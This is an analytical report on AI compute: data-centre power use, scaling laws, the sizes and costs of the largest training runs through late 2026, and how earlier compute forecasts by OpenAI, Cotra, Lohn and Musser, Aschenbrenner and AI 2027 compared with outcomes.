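Efficiency gains can't offset the growth in computing to the same extent again. An AI site that uses 20% on top of its computing load for cooling and other overhead would save only a sixth of its power by eliminating that overhead entirely. Its chips are already busy most of the time, so using them more fully would save little. The remaining savings must come from more efficient chips, which EPRI estimates improve by 26–40% a year. Even at the top of that range, power demand would stay flat only if the world's computing capacity grew no faster than 1.4x a year, and it grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. US demand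 for data-centre electricity had already doubled between 2018 and 2023, before most of the AI boom.

Software is improving faster than chips. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says that the power needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones 50% more, because more people used AI and used it for heavier work. Agents also add work that a count of AI chips misses. Mytton (2026) notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that they repeatedly call on ordinary processors, databases and storage.

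Today's forecasts may still be unreliable. Koomey and Masanet complain in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI lack rigour. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites an estimate that data centres could use nearly 1,050 TWh in 2026. The IEA's figure for 2025 was 485 TWh, and another year of 17% growth would bring it to about 570. Even if the higher estimate counted a few things that the IEA leaves out, it was far too high, as earlier forecasts had been. EPRI's 2024 forecast, on the other hand, was too low.

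Huber and Mills had to guess how much power a typical computer drew. Analysts can now look up a chip's power rating, and Epoch AI checks the largest sites against satellite images and permits, so an eightfold error in estimates of today's load is unlikely. But adding up every campus announced for 2030 could still overestimate the number of chips by a factor of two or more.

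## How much compute the largest training runs use

Developers had several times as many AI chips in late 2026 as in early 2025, but the largest known training run was only slightly bigger. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, released in February 2025. Grok 4 raised the record that July to about 5 × 10²⁶. Had the record grown 5x a year from Grok 3 onwards, it would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP in August 2025 and reached nearly 8 × 10²⁷ by November 2026. There is some evidence that developers stopped making their runs much bigger, and some that outsiders lost the ability to tell how big the runs are.

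### Why forecasters expected fivefold growth

Forecasts of ever-larger runs start from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token. The usual form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other four numbers come from the fit, and the exponents are usually around 0.3. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many parameters halve the second term, and ten times as many tokens halve the third.

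For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Meta trained the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation.

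Halving the avoidable part of the loss therefore takes ten times the parameters and ten times the data, or 100 times the compute. OpenAI used to increase compute by roughly the same factor from one numbered GPT model to the next. By the same formula, compute has to grow 5x a year to cut the avoidable loss by about a fifth each year. The formula doesn't measure how much that reduction is worth to customers, so it can't show that anyone will keep paying for it.

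GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, and Grok 3 used 22 times as much two years later, which is growth of about 5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have become 1.4x longer each year since 2020 and that the compute available per dollar of hardware has grown 1.35x a year. Those two factors multiply to 1.9x a year, so the remaining growth of about 2.6x a year came from developers spending more on the hardware for each run.

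### What changed with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one was big enough. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

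OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Continuing the GPT series' trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. But OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to more effective post-training, the further training that makes a model better at particular tasks. Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then found ways to make much better use of post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, at a small fraction of the cost. A model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

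Suppose a developer would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million and $2 million would do as well, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. (These are round numbers for illustration. Training GPT-4.5 probably cost somewhat less than the $500 million or so that xAI spent on Grok 4.)

OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because a smaller model was the quickest way to a better product. In reinforcement learning, every attempt at a problem takes more time and compute with a bigger model. OpenAI also needed experiments to find out what worked, and high-quality problems that take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

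This doesn't mean that scaling laws had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted the relation between pre-training compute and benchmark scores on eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another and so probably trained with similar efficiency. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored about as well as the fit predicted, or slightly better. But this is a fairly easy test to pass, because OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 roughly two years after GPT-4. If algorithms had improved 3x a year in that time, GPT-4.5 should have scored like a model with 90 times GPT-4's compute.

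Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. In the example above, post-training would match pre-training after four months, and tripling it again would double the compute for the whole run, so further scaling would require much larger runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that a shortage of good data or reinforcement-learning problems could prevent this. OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name. They could have used several times as much compute as GPT-5, and more than GPT-4.5, without exceeding Grok 4's record.

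Another problem is that the trend line covers the largest models rather than the best ones. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while growth of 5x a year would have meant 56 times as much by the end of that period. Some much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller competitors on benchmarks, so developers had little reason to copy them.

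### A small part of the research budget

OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although its flagship model's training run shrank that year. Much of the money went to experiments and to generating training data. Epoch AI checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending before going public. Both had published most of their models, so Epoch AI could estimate what the final training runs cost. At all three companies, the final runs accounted for less than half of the spending on compute for research and training.

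Epoch AI argues that smaller companies can't avoid the expense of experiments by copying what works, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

The largest training runs are now small relative to the available hardware. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, which could have repeated Grok 4's training in about nine days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. That is 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, nearly enough to train Grok 4. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the site could do about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, close to the size of the run that the fictional leading company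 in AI 2027 finishes in March 2027.

Investors can't judge chip orders well from the size of the largest training run. OpenAI's compute grew more than fourfold in 2025, while the largest known run in the industry stayed almost the same size.

### The record in late 2026

In late September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary may be out of date, since it also listed the largest data centre at 700,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's June list already included a larger one.

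Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Grok 4 alone would account for a twelvefold rise, since it used 24 times GPT-4's compute at about half the cost per operation. This indirectly suggests that no run much more expensive than Grok 4 had entered the database by July.

The largest training run with a public estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although developers have probably carried out larger ones. The blogger alby13 (2026) reported in April that xAI was training seven models at once at Colossus 2, and that Elon Musk had said the largest, with 10 trillion parameters, would need about two months of pre-training. The equivalent of 500,000 H100s running at 40% of peak could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in two months, and Colossus 2 had three times that capacity by November.

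But a 10-trillion-parameter model wouldn't necessarily set a compute record. If xAI trained it on 50 trillion tokens, the run would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with every parameter used for every token, but only 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's total, with 5% of the parameters used for each token. Musk's parameter count alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

### Estimating what developers don't disclose

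Few leading developers publish their training compute, so most figures are estimates. If Epoch AI knows a model's parameters and training tokens, it uses the formula above. Otherwise, it works from the number of chips and the length of the run, or backwards from the reported cost. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives Epoch AI's labels and the 90% range that goes with each:

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical evidence |
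|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | technical details from the developer |
| Likely | 10x either way | a detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast, the size of a known data centre |
| Speculative | 31x either way | the compute of other models with similar abilities |

Even with the best label, an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could mean anything from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷.

When Epoch AI has no usable information about a model's training, it sometimes infers the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, the analysts hid known compute values and tried to recover them. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). The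 estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ about threefold depending on the method. Its test scores suggest 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas ten times GPT-4's compute, the increase OpenAI was aiming for, would be 2.1 × 10²⁶. The second figure is more believable because a model trained with a lot of compute can still score lower than expected on benchmarks.

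The method also fails for reasoning models, whose scores depend on how long they reason before answering. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives no numerical estimate for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly every leading model is now a reasoning model, so the record for the largest training run has become harder to track at a time when developers had enough chips to break it.

Regulation has helped only a little so far. Developers that sell general-purpose models in the European Union have to publish a summary of their training data, but they can report its size in broad bands. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI put Grok 4.5 in the largest available band for text, images, audio and video. Those bands have no upper limit, so they are little use for calculating $6ND$.

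### Why runs shouldn't last much longer than nine months

Longer runs have contributed to past growth, and they can't keep lengthening indefinitely. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training time, but it also commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. If algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, starting a year earlier makes each day of training worth about a quarter as much ($3 \times 1.35 = 4.05$). The useful compute from a run of $L$ years is then proportional to

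$$L \times 4.05^{-L}$$

which is largest when

$$L = \frac{1}{\ln 4.05} \approx 0.71\ \text{years}$$

or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because nobody knows the pace of algorithmic progress very well. At 2x a year the best length would be about 12 months, and at 6x it would be under six. The calculation leaves out growth in budgets on purpose, since a developer that buys more chips halfway through can add them to the run.

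If training runs keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, they will reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5x to about 3.6x a year, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. That would take 40% more chips each year than they would otherwise have used, so Nvidia investors have no obvious reason to fear the limit.

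The limit is soft in any case. By the formula above, a full-year run gives 94% of the maximum benefit. A 100-day run gives 71% while using the chips for only 38% of the time, leaving them free for other work for the remaining five months, so runs will probably never last nine months. On the 1.4x trend, a frontier run in April 2026 would have lasted about six months, three times as long as the pre-training that Musk described, though reinforcement learning would add to his figure.

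Epoch AI has itself used a slower trend for the length of training runs. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from runs of 100 days and assumes they lengthen by only 13% a year in its median case, partly because competition pushes developers to release new models often.

### Better algorithms

Improvements in algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI cites estimates ranging from 1.8x to 5.3x a year, and its own central figure is 3x. After two years, matching today's best model would take about a third of the compute at the low end of that range and about 1/28 at the high end.

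It is tempting to conclude that developers will need fewer chips, as many investors did when DeepSeek's cheap models set off a fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025. Whether they will depends on how customers respond. If better algorithms cut the compute for a task by a factor of $k$, and each 1% fall in cost raises use by $\varepsilon$%, total compute changes by a factor of

$$k^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

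With $k = 3$, compute falls by 42% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and rises by 73% if it is 1.5. (This assumes that providers pass the savings on.)

Competition also gives developers a reason to buy more compute, separate from prices. If the best algorithms make each chip three times as productive in research, a company that then uses a third as many chips gets the same research done as before, while a competitor that keeps all of its chips pulls ahead. In 2025, a more efficient method made OpenAI's flagship model cheaper to train and the company still spent more on research, which fits this explanation. But this is only one company in one year, and customer demand was growing quickly for other reasons. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its model of training investment because there is so little evidence on whether it raises or lowers investment.

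### Forecasts that are still open

*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will publish a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. In mid-December 2025, the consensus probability was 81% for an American developer and 55% for a developer from another country (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*).

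Enough chips exist for many such runs, so the main obstacle to a "yes" may be a lack of disclosure. The question will be resolved using developers' statements or, if there are none, Epoch AI's estimates, even uncertain ones. An estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁷ labelled speculative would count, even though the true figure could be as low as 3.5 × 10²⁵. But a developer or Epoch AI has to publish a number, and a year after the question opened, Epoch AI's summary still ranked Grok 4 first.

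The 55% looks too high. The largest non-American run with a compute estimate on the mid-2025 list was Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027 would require growth of more than 5x a year, mostly from Chinese companies that have trouble buying the best chips.

Other forecasts estimate how many models will exceed a given threshold of training compute. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, hardware and run length. It then assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below that level much as it had been since 2010. It counted a model and its post-trained versions as one model.

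| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 | 2027 |

In the median case, the compute used by the largest training run keeps growing 4.6x a year. The analysts first estimated that its cluster would cost $300 billion in 2030, but lowered the estimate when they found that all the training runs together would need an implausible amount of power. In the conservative case, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their budgets.

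In the near term, the count depends most on how many developers stay within a tenth of the record, which ranges from 3 to 56 models in 2030 across the scenarios. The mid-2025 list had only two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 was a speculative estimate. If more developers follow OpenAI in training smaller models for longer with reinforcement learning, the median of 30 will be too high.

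A separate projection, also based on Epoch AI's data, gives 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above this threshold pose systemic risk. Epoch AI had identified 33 such models by mid-2025 and couldn't rule out another 22, so even the low end would mean that the number roughly doubles or triples in three and a half years. The threshold is now about a fiftieth of the compute used in the record training run, so the forecast should hold even if the largest runs stop growing for a long time.

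## How earlier compute forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been extrapolating AI compute since at least 2018, and enough of their target dates have passed to compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Forecasts of how many AI chips exist have mostly been close. Forecasts of the largest training run have tended to be much too high, and most forecasts of spending have been too low. Each ratio below is the forecast divided by the outcome, so 2 means the forecast was twice the actual figure.

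### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known models and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11x a year. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. OpenAI gave no figures for later years. It thought the trend could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, and that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term.

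In *AI and Compute*, a report for a Georgetown University research centre, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that the trend implied a largest training run of 20,000 petaFLOPS-days by mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. (One petaFLOPS-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) GPT-3 took about 3,600, so the trend was 5.5 times too high after two years. For the end of 2021, the trend implied just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Extended at the same pace, it was about 80 times too high when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 1,000 times too high when Grok 4 followed in July 2025.

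The miss looks smaller in time than in FLOP because the trend line is so steep. Lohn and Musser's version of the line projected a training run of Grok 4's size for about September 2022, so the actual run came less than three years late.

The ratios also depend on where the trend line starts. Lohn and Musser's line runs well below AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017. A line starting from AlphaGo Zero itself would have reached about a million petaFLOPS-days by mid-2020, about 270 times the compute used to train GPT-3. With either starting point, the trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI described it. The blog post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings.

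OpenAI's account of the growth suggests why it was hard to sustain. Until 2014, most of the runs on its chart used one to eight processors, and over the next two years the large ones used 10 to 100. Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more processors at once and being willing to pay for them. By 2018 the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, so another thousandfold increase at the same prices would have cost billions. Within two months of OpenAI's publication, Ryan Carey warned in a guest post for AI Impacts that experiments growing this fast would "quickly become unaffordable" (Carey, 2018).

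The compute used in the largest known training run still grew about 2.9x a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, doubling roughly every eight months.

### When cost would end the trend

Lohn and Musser expected the trend to end because training was expensive, chips were scarce, and thousands of processors were hard to coordinate. They priced future runs at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. At that price, the largest run would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend should break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

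The compute trend had broken, so Lohn and Musser's main prediction was right, but cost can't have been the reason. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, and Lohn and Musser estimated that a trillion-parameter model Nvidia had outlined would cost about $19 million. The big technology companies could have paid many times that.

Some inputs to their calculation, such as the price of compute, can be checked separately. At $450 per petaFLOPS-day, Grok 4 would have cost $2.6 billion, about five times the roughly $500 million that xAI spent. Even with the fastest price decline they considered, it would have cost nearly $800 million.

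Lohn and Musser's count of chips was further off. They estimated that about 35 million accelerators a year were reaching data centres and assumed that each performed like an Nvidia A100. Together these would equal roughly 14 million H100s a year, a rate chip makers reached only in 2025. In the last quarter of 2022, Nvidia and Google together added the equivalent of about 91,000 H100s, so the estimate was probably tens of times too high. Lohn and Musser correctly said that it was likely an overestimate and that precision didn't matter, because when demand doubles every 3.4 months, a 40-fold error in supply moves the breaking point by only a year and a half.

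They also made a surprisingly good guess about GPT-4, which nobody outside OpenAI had seen. They defined it as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 240,000 petaFLOPS-days, and estimates of its cost range from $50 million to $100 million.

Their advice to policymakers has held up less well. They said future progress would rest far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, but the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. A reader who accepted their correct claim that growth of 11x a year was impossible could still have been badly surprised by growth of 4x a year.

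### What the most expensive run would cost

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when AI might match human abilities. She used the human brain and other biological "anchors" to estimate how much compute such an AI would need, and then estimated when somebody would be able to pay for it, which required forecasting the cost of the largest training run. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, an essay written before the 2025 result was known, gives her forecast as $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion by 2025.

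GPT-3 cost less than a quarter of Cotra's forecast for 2020. She argued that unreleased models probably cost two to eight times as much as public ones, which would put the most expensive model that year at $9 million to $37 million. That would make her forecast about right, but outsiders cannot check this.

For 2025 she was about 2.5 times too high. Her $1 billion was in 2020 prices, and Grok 4's $500 million is about $400 million in those prices. (She had become slightly less confident of a billion-dollar run by 2022. The essay's own guess, halfway between her forecast and a more conservative one, was $650 million.)

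Her implied forecast of the run's size was much better than her forecast of its cost. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Her two errors nearly cancelled, because the run cost less than half of what she expected but each dollar bought about three times as much computing as she had assumed.

Cotra's report predicted human-level AI in the 2050s, a conclusion that held up poorly even though its compute forecasts were good. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but far off on algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the retrospective uses an estimate of 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. Cotra had said at the time that algorithmic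 progress was the input she had researched least.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, answered a similar question about cost. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 had probably already passed that figure. AI 2027 dates GPT-4's training to mid-2022, and even the low estimate of its cost is $50 million.

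By the end of 2024 the gap was probably much wider. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, so it must have done much of the training in 2024, and the run may have cost nearly $500 million. If that run counts, the forecast was less than a tenth of the outcome. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow slowly afterwards. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's two years.

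The tournament's forecasters didn't do well on hardware either. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, an early comparison with Cotra's figures, the estimate of operations per dollar soon fell outside the tournament's 90% interval. Cotra's figure was also wrong, but closer.

The superforecasters' error is partly excusable because GPT-4 was still secret when they made their predictions. They seem to have extrapolated from publicly known costs, which did not yet include those of at least one large model.

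### Clusters and chips

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the largest training cluster would have roughly 100,000 H100e in 2024, 1 million in 2026 and 10 million in 2028. The largest data centre had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, 760,000 in June 2026 and about 1.5 million in November 2026.

He rounded to powers of ten, so anything from about 300,000 to 3 million in 2026 would have made his forecast look right. His growth rate of tenfold every two years, or 3.2x a year, is a stricter test, and the record has grown about 3.3x a year since August 2024. But he was forecasting clusters for training, and nobody outside the companies knows of a training run that has made full use of a cluster this size.

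AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, covers more quantities than any of the others, and its figures for 2025 can now be checked. It predicted that the world would have 18 million H100 equivalents "available" at the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million had been sold by then and 16 million were operating, or 12 million assuming a longer installation delay. If "available" means sold, the forecast was 10% too low. If it means operating, the forecast was 13% too high, or 50% too high with the longer delay.

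Part of this accuracy came from errors in opposite directions, because AI 2027 overestimated the starting stock and underestimated growth in 2025. It put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025 implies a starting figure of just under 7 million. AI 2027 then forecast that chipmakers would produce 11 million during 2025, and they sold about 13 million.

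The forecasts for individual companies were less even:

| Owner | AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2025 (H100e) | Epoch AI's estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million | about 5 million bought, 4 million operating |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million bought |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 600,000 to 700,000 |

The forecasts add AI 2027's expected gains for 2025 to its estimates for the end of 2024. The worst forecast was for xAI. It started from the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, while the forecasts for Google and Meta could be based on budgets that these public companies had given their shareholders.

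AI 2027 puts the leading developer's 2025 compute costs at $12.5 billion in its table of how the developer uses its chips and at $16 billion in its financial table. The comparison here uses $16 billion because the financial table forecasts costs and revenue together. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion, so that forecast was almost exact, while the other figure would have been 23% too low. The forecast of how much compute the money would provide was also close. AI 2027 forecast that the leader would have an average of 1 million H100e during the year, and OpenAI's average was about 0.9 million if its compute grew at a steady percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.7 million.

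AI 2027 did worse on training runs. Its fictional leading company finishes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ in February 2026. The largest known runs at those dates were Grok 3, at less than half the first figure, and Grok 4, at an eighth of the second. Since the forecast of the leader's total compute was about right, the error must lie in how much of it went into one model. (The power forecast, 15 GW, was also too low, because the chips sold by the end of the year needed about 30.)

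### Annual spending

Companies have spent more than they planned. AI 2027 lists the 2025 capital spending that four of them had announced by early that year: $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google and $65 billion at Meta. These total $320 billion, 42% more than the $226 billion AI 2027 gives for the same companies in 2024. Epoch AI reports that hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% in 2025, which would bring the four to about $385 billion. An investor who had added up the announcements would have underestimated that spending by 17%.

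Plans for later spending moved even more, rising 131% in the year to May 2026, so the earlier plans were only 43% of the later ones. Outside analysts haven't corrected for this. Within a year, UBS's forecast for 2027 had overtaken its earlier forecast for 2030. The newer figure is still a forecast, so it doesn't yet prove the older one wrong, but the older one will look too low unless UBS cuts the newer one sharply.

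Epoch AI has forecast more accurately by extending the trend. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the group projected in February 2026 that the hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. In June it said its projections of $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027 were on track.

This was an easy test, however. About half the quarter had passed when Epoch AI made the projection, and assuming no change from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have given a figure only 10% too low. The 2026 total is a harder test. Spending grew 11% in the first quarter and had to grow about 14% in each of the remaining three to reach $770 billion.

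### The scores together

A five-year forecast should have a bigger error than one made nine months ahead. To compare them, the last column of the table converts each ratio $r$ into an average error per year over the $T$ years between the forecast and the outcome:

$$e = \max\left(r, \tfrac{1}{r}\right)^{1/T}$$

A perfect forecast has an error of 1x. A forecast that is twice or half the outcome after two years has an error of 1.4x.

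| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Outcome | Ratio | Error per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, May 2018 | largest run, mid-2020 | 20,000 petaFLOPS-days | 3,600 | 5.5 | 2.3x |
| OpenAI's trend, May 2018 | largest run, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 | 2.6x |
| Cotra, 2020 | costliest run, end of 2020 | $20 million | $4.6 million | 4.3 | too soon to say |
| Cotra, 2020 | costliest run, 2025 (2020 prices) | $1 billion | $400 million | 2.5 | 1.2x |
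| Cotra, 2020 | largest run, 2025 (implied) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 | 1.05x |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | end of the 3.4-month trend | by early 2025 | by 2020 | correct | |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | cost of a run of Grok 4's size (implied) | $2.6 billion | $500 million | 5 | 1.6x |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | costliest run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | $50 million to nearly $500 million | 0.07 to 0.7 | 1.2x to 3x |
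| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100e | 0.76 to 1.5 million | 0.7 to 1.3 | up to 1.2x |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | chip stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 16 million operating | 0.9 or 1.1 | 1.2x |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | leader's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion | 1.0 | 1.0x |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 | 12x |
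| Four companies' plans, early 2025 | their capital spending, 2025 | $320 billion | $385 billion | 0.8 | 1.2x |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | hyperscalers' spending, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion | 0.99 | too soon to say |

The error per year exaggerates misses over periods shorter than a year, so the 12x for AI 2027's training run overstates how far off the forecast was. The actual error was eightfold over ten months, which is still bad.

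### Which quantities are hard to forecast

Adjusting for time doesn't change the ranking much. Forecasts of chip stocks, cluster sizes and annual budgets were off by about 1.2x a year or less. Forecasts of the largest run, except Cotra's, were off by more than 2x a year, and errors in forecasts of the cost of a single run were in between.

The stock of AI chips is easier to forecast partly because so much of it already exists. When AI 2027 came out, chips sold before 2025 made up about a third of the total it had to predict, and chipmakers had already planned most of their 2025 production. Clusters take a year or more to build, so the largest one of 2026 was being planned within months of Aschenbrenner's essay. Training runs are harder to forecast because a developer can decide within weeks to split its chips among several smaller models, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

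A forecast can also be right about the size of training runs but wrong about their cost, as Cotra's was. Her errors in spending and hardware prices happened to cancel, but Lohn and Musser's calculation had no second error to offset the one in hardware prices, so it overstated the cost of future runs by a factor of five.

If an error of 1.2x a year is a rough guide to the future, it would compound to about 1.6x over the 2.7 years from AI 2027's publication to the end of 2027. Its forecast of 100 million H100e would then become a range of about 60 to 160 million, which covers all but the most extreme projections based on recent chip output. A comparable range for the largest training run would be too wide to be useful.

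Accuracy seems to depend less on the forecasting method than on the quantity being forecast. AI 2027 came close on the total stock of compute, using a supply model, but its prediction for the size of training runs, which was based on that stock, was eight times too high. Simple extrapolation produced the worst forecast in the table and some of the best. OpenAI's trend line was fitted to a period in which researchers went from using a handful of processors to thousands, while Aschenbrenner's and Epoch AI's trends described companies that were already spending billions and had announced plans to spend more.

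The only survey in the table did poorly because its forecasts were too low. Its forecasters had two more years of evidence than Cotra, but their cost estimate was less accurate. This may be because surveys tend to average away extreme views, or it may only reflect the secrecy around GPT-4. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticized Cotra's model for using single values for inputs such as hardware prices where it should have used ranges, and the same criticism applies to several of the other models. With single values, readers can't see which input would throw the forecast off most if it were wrong.

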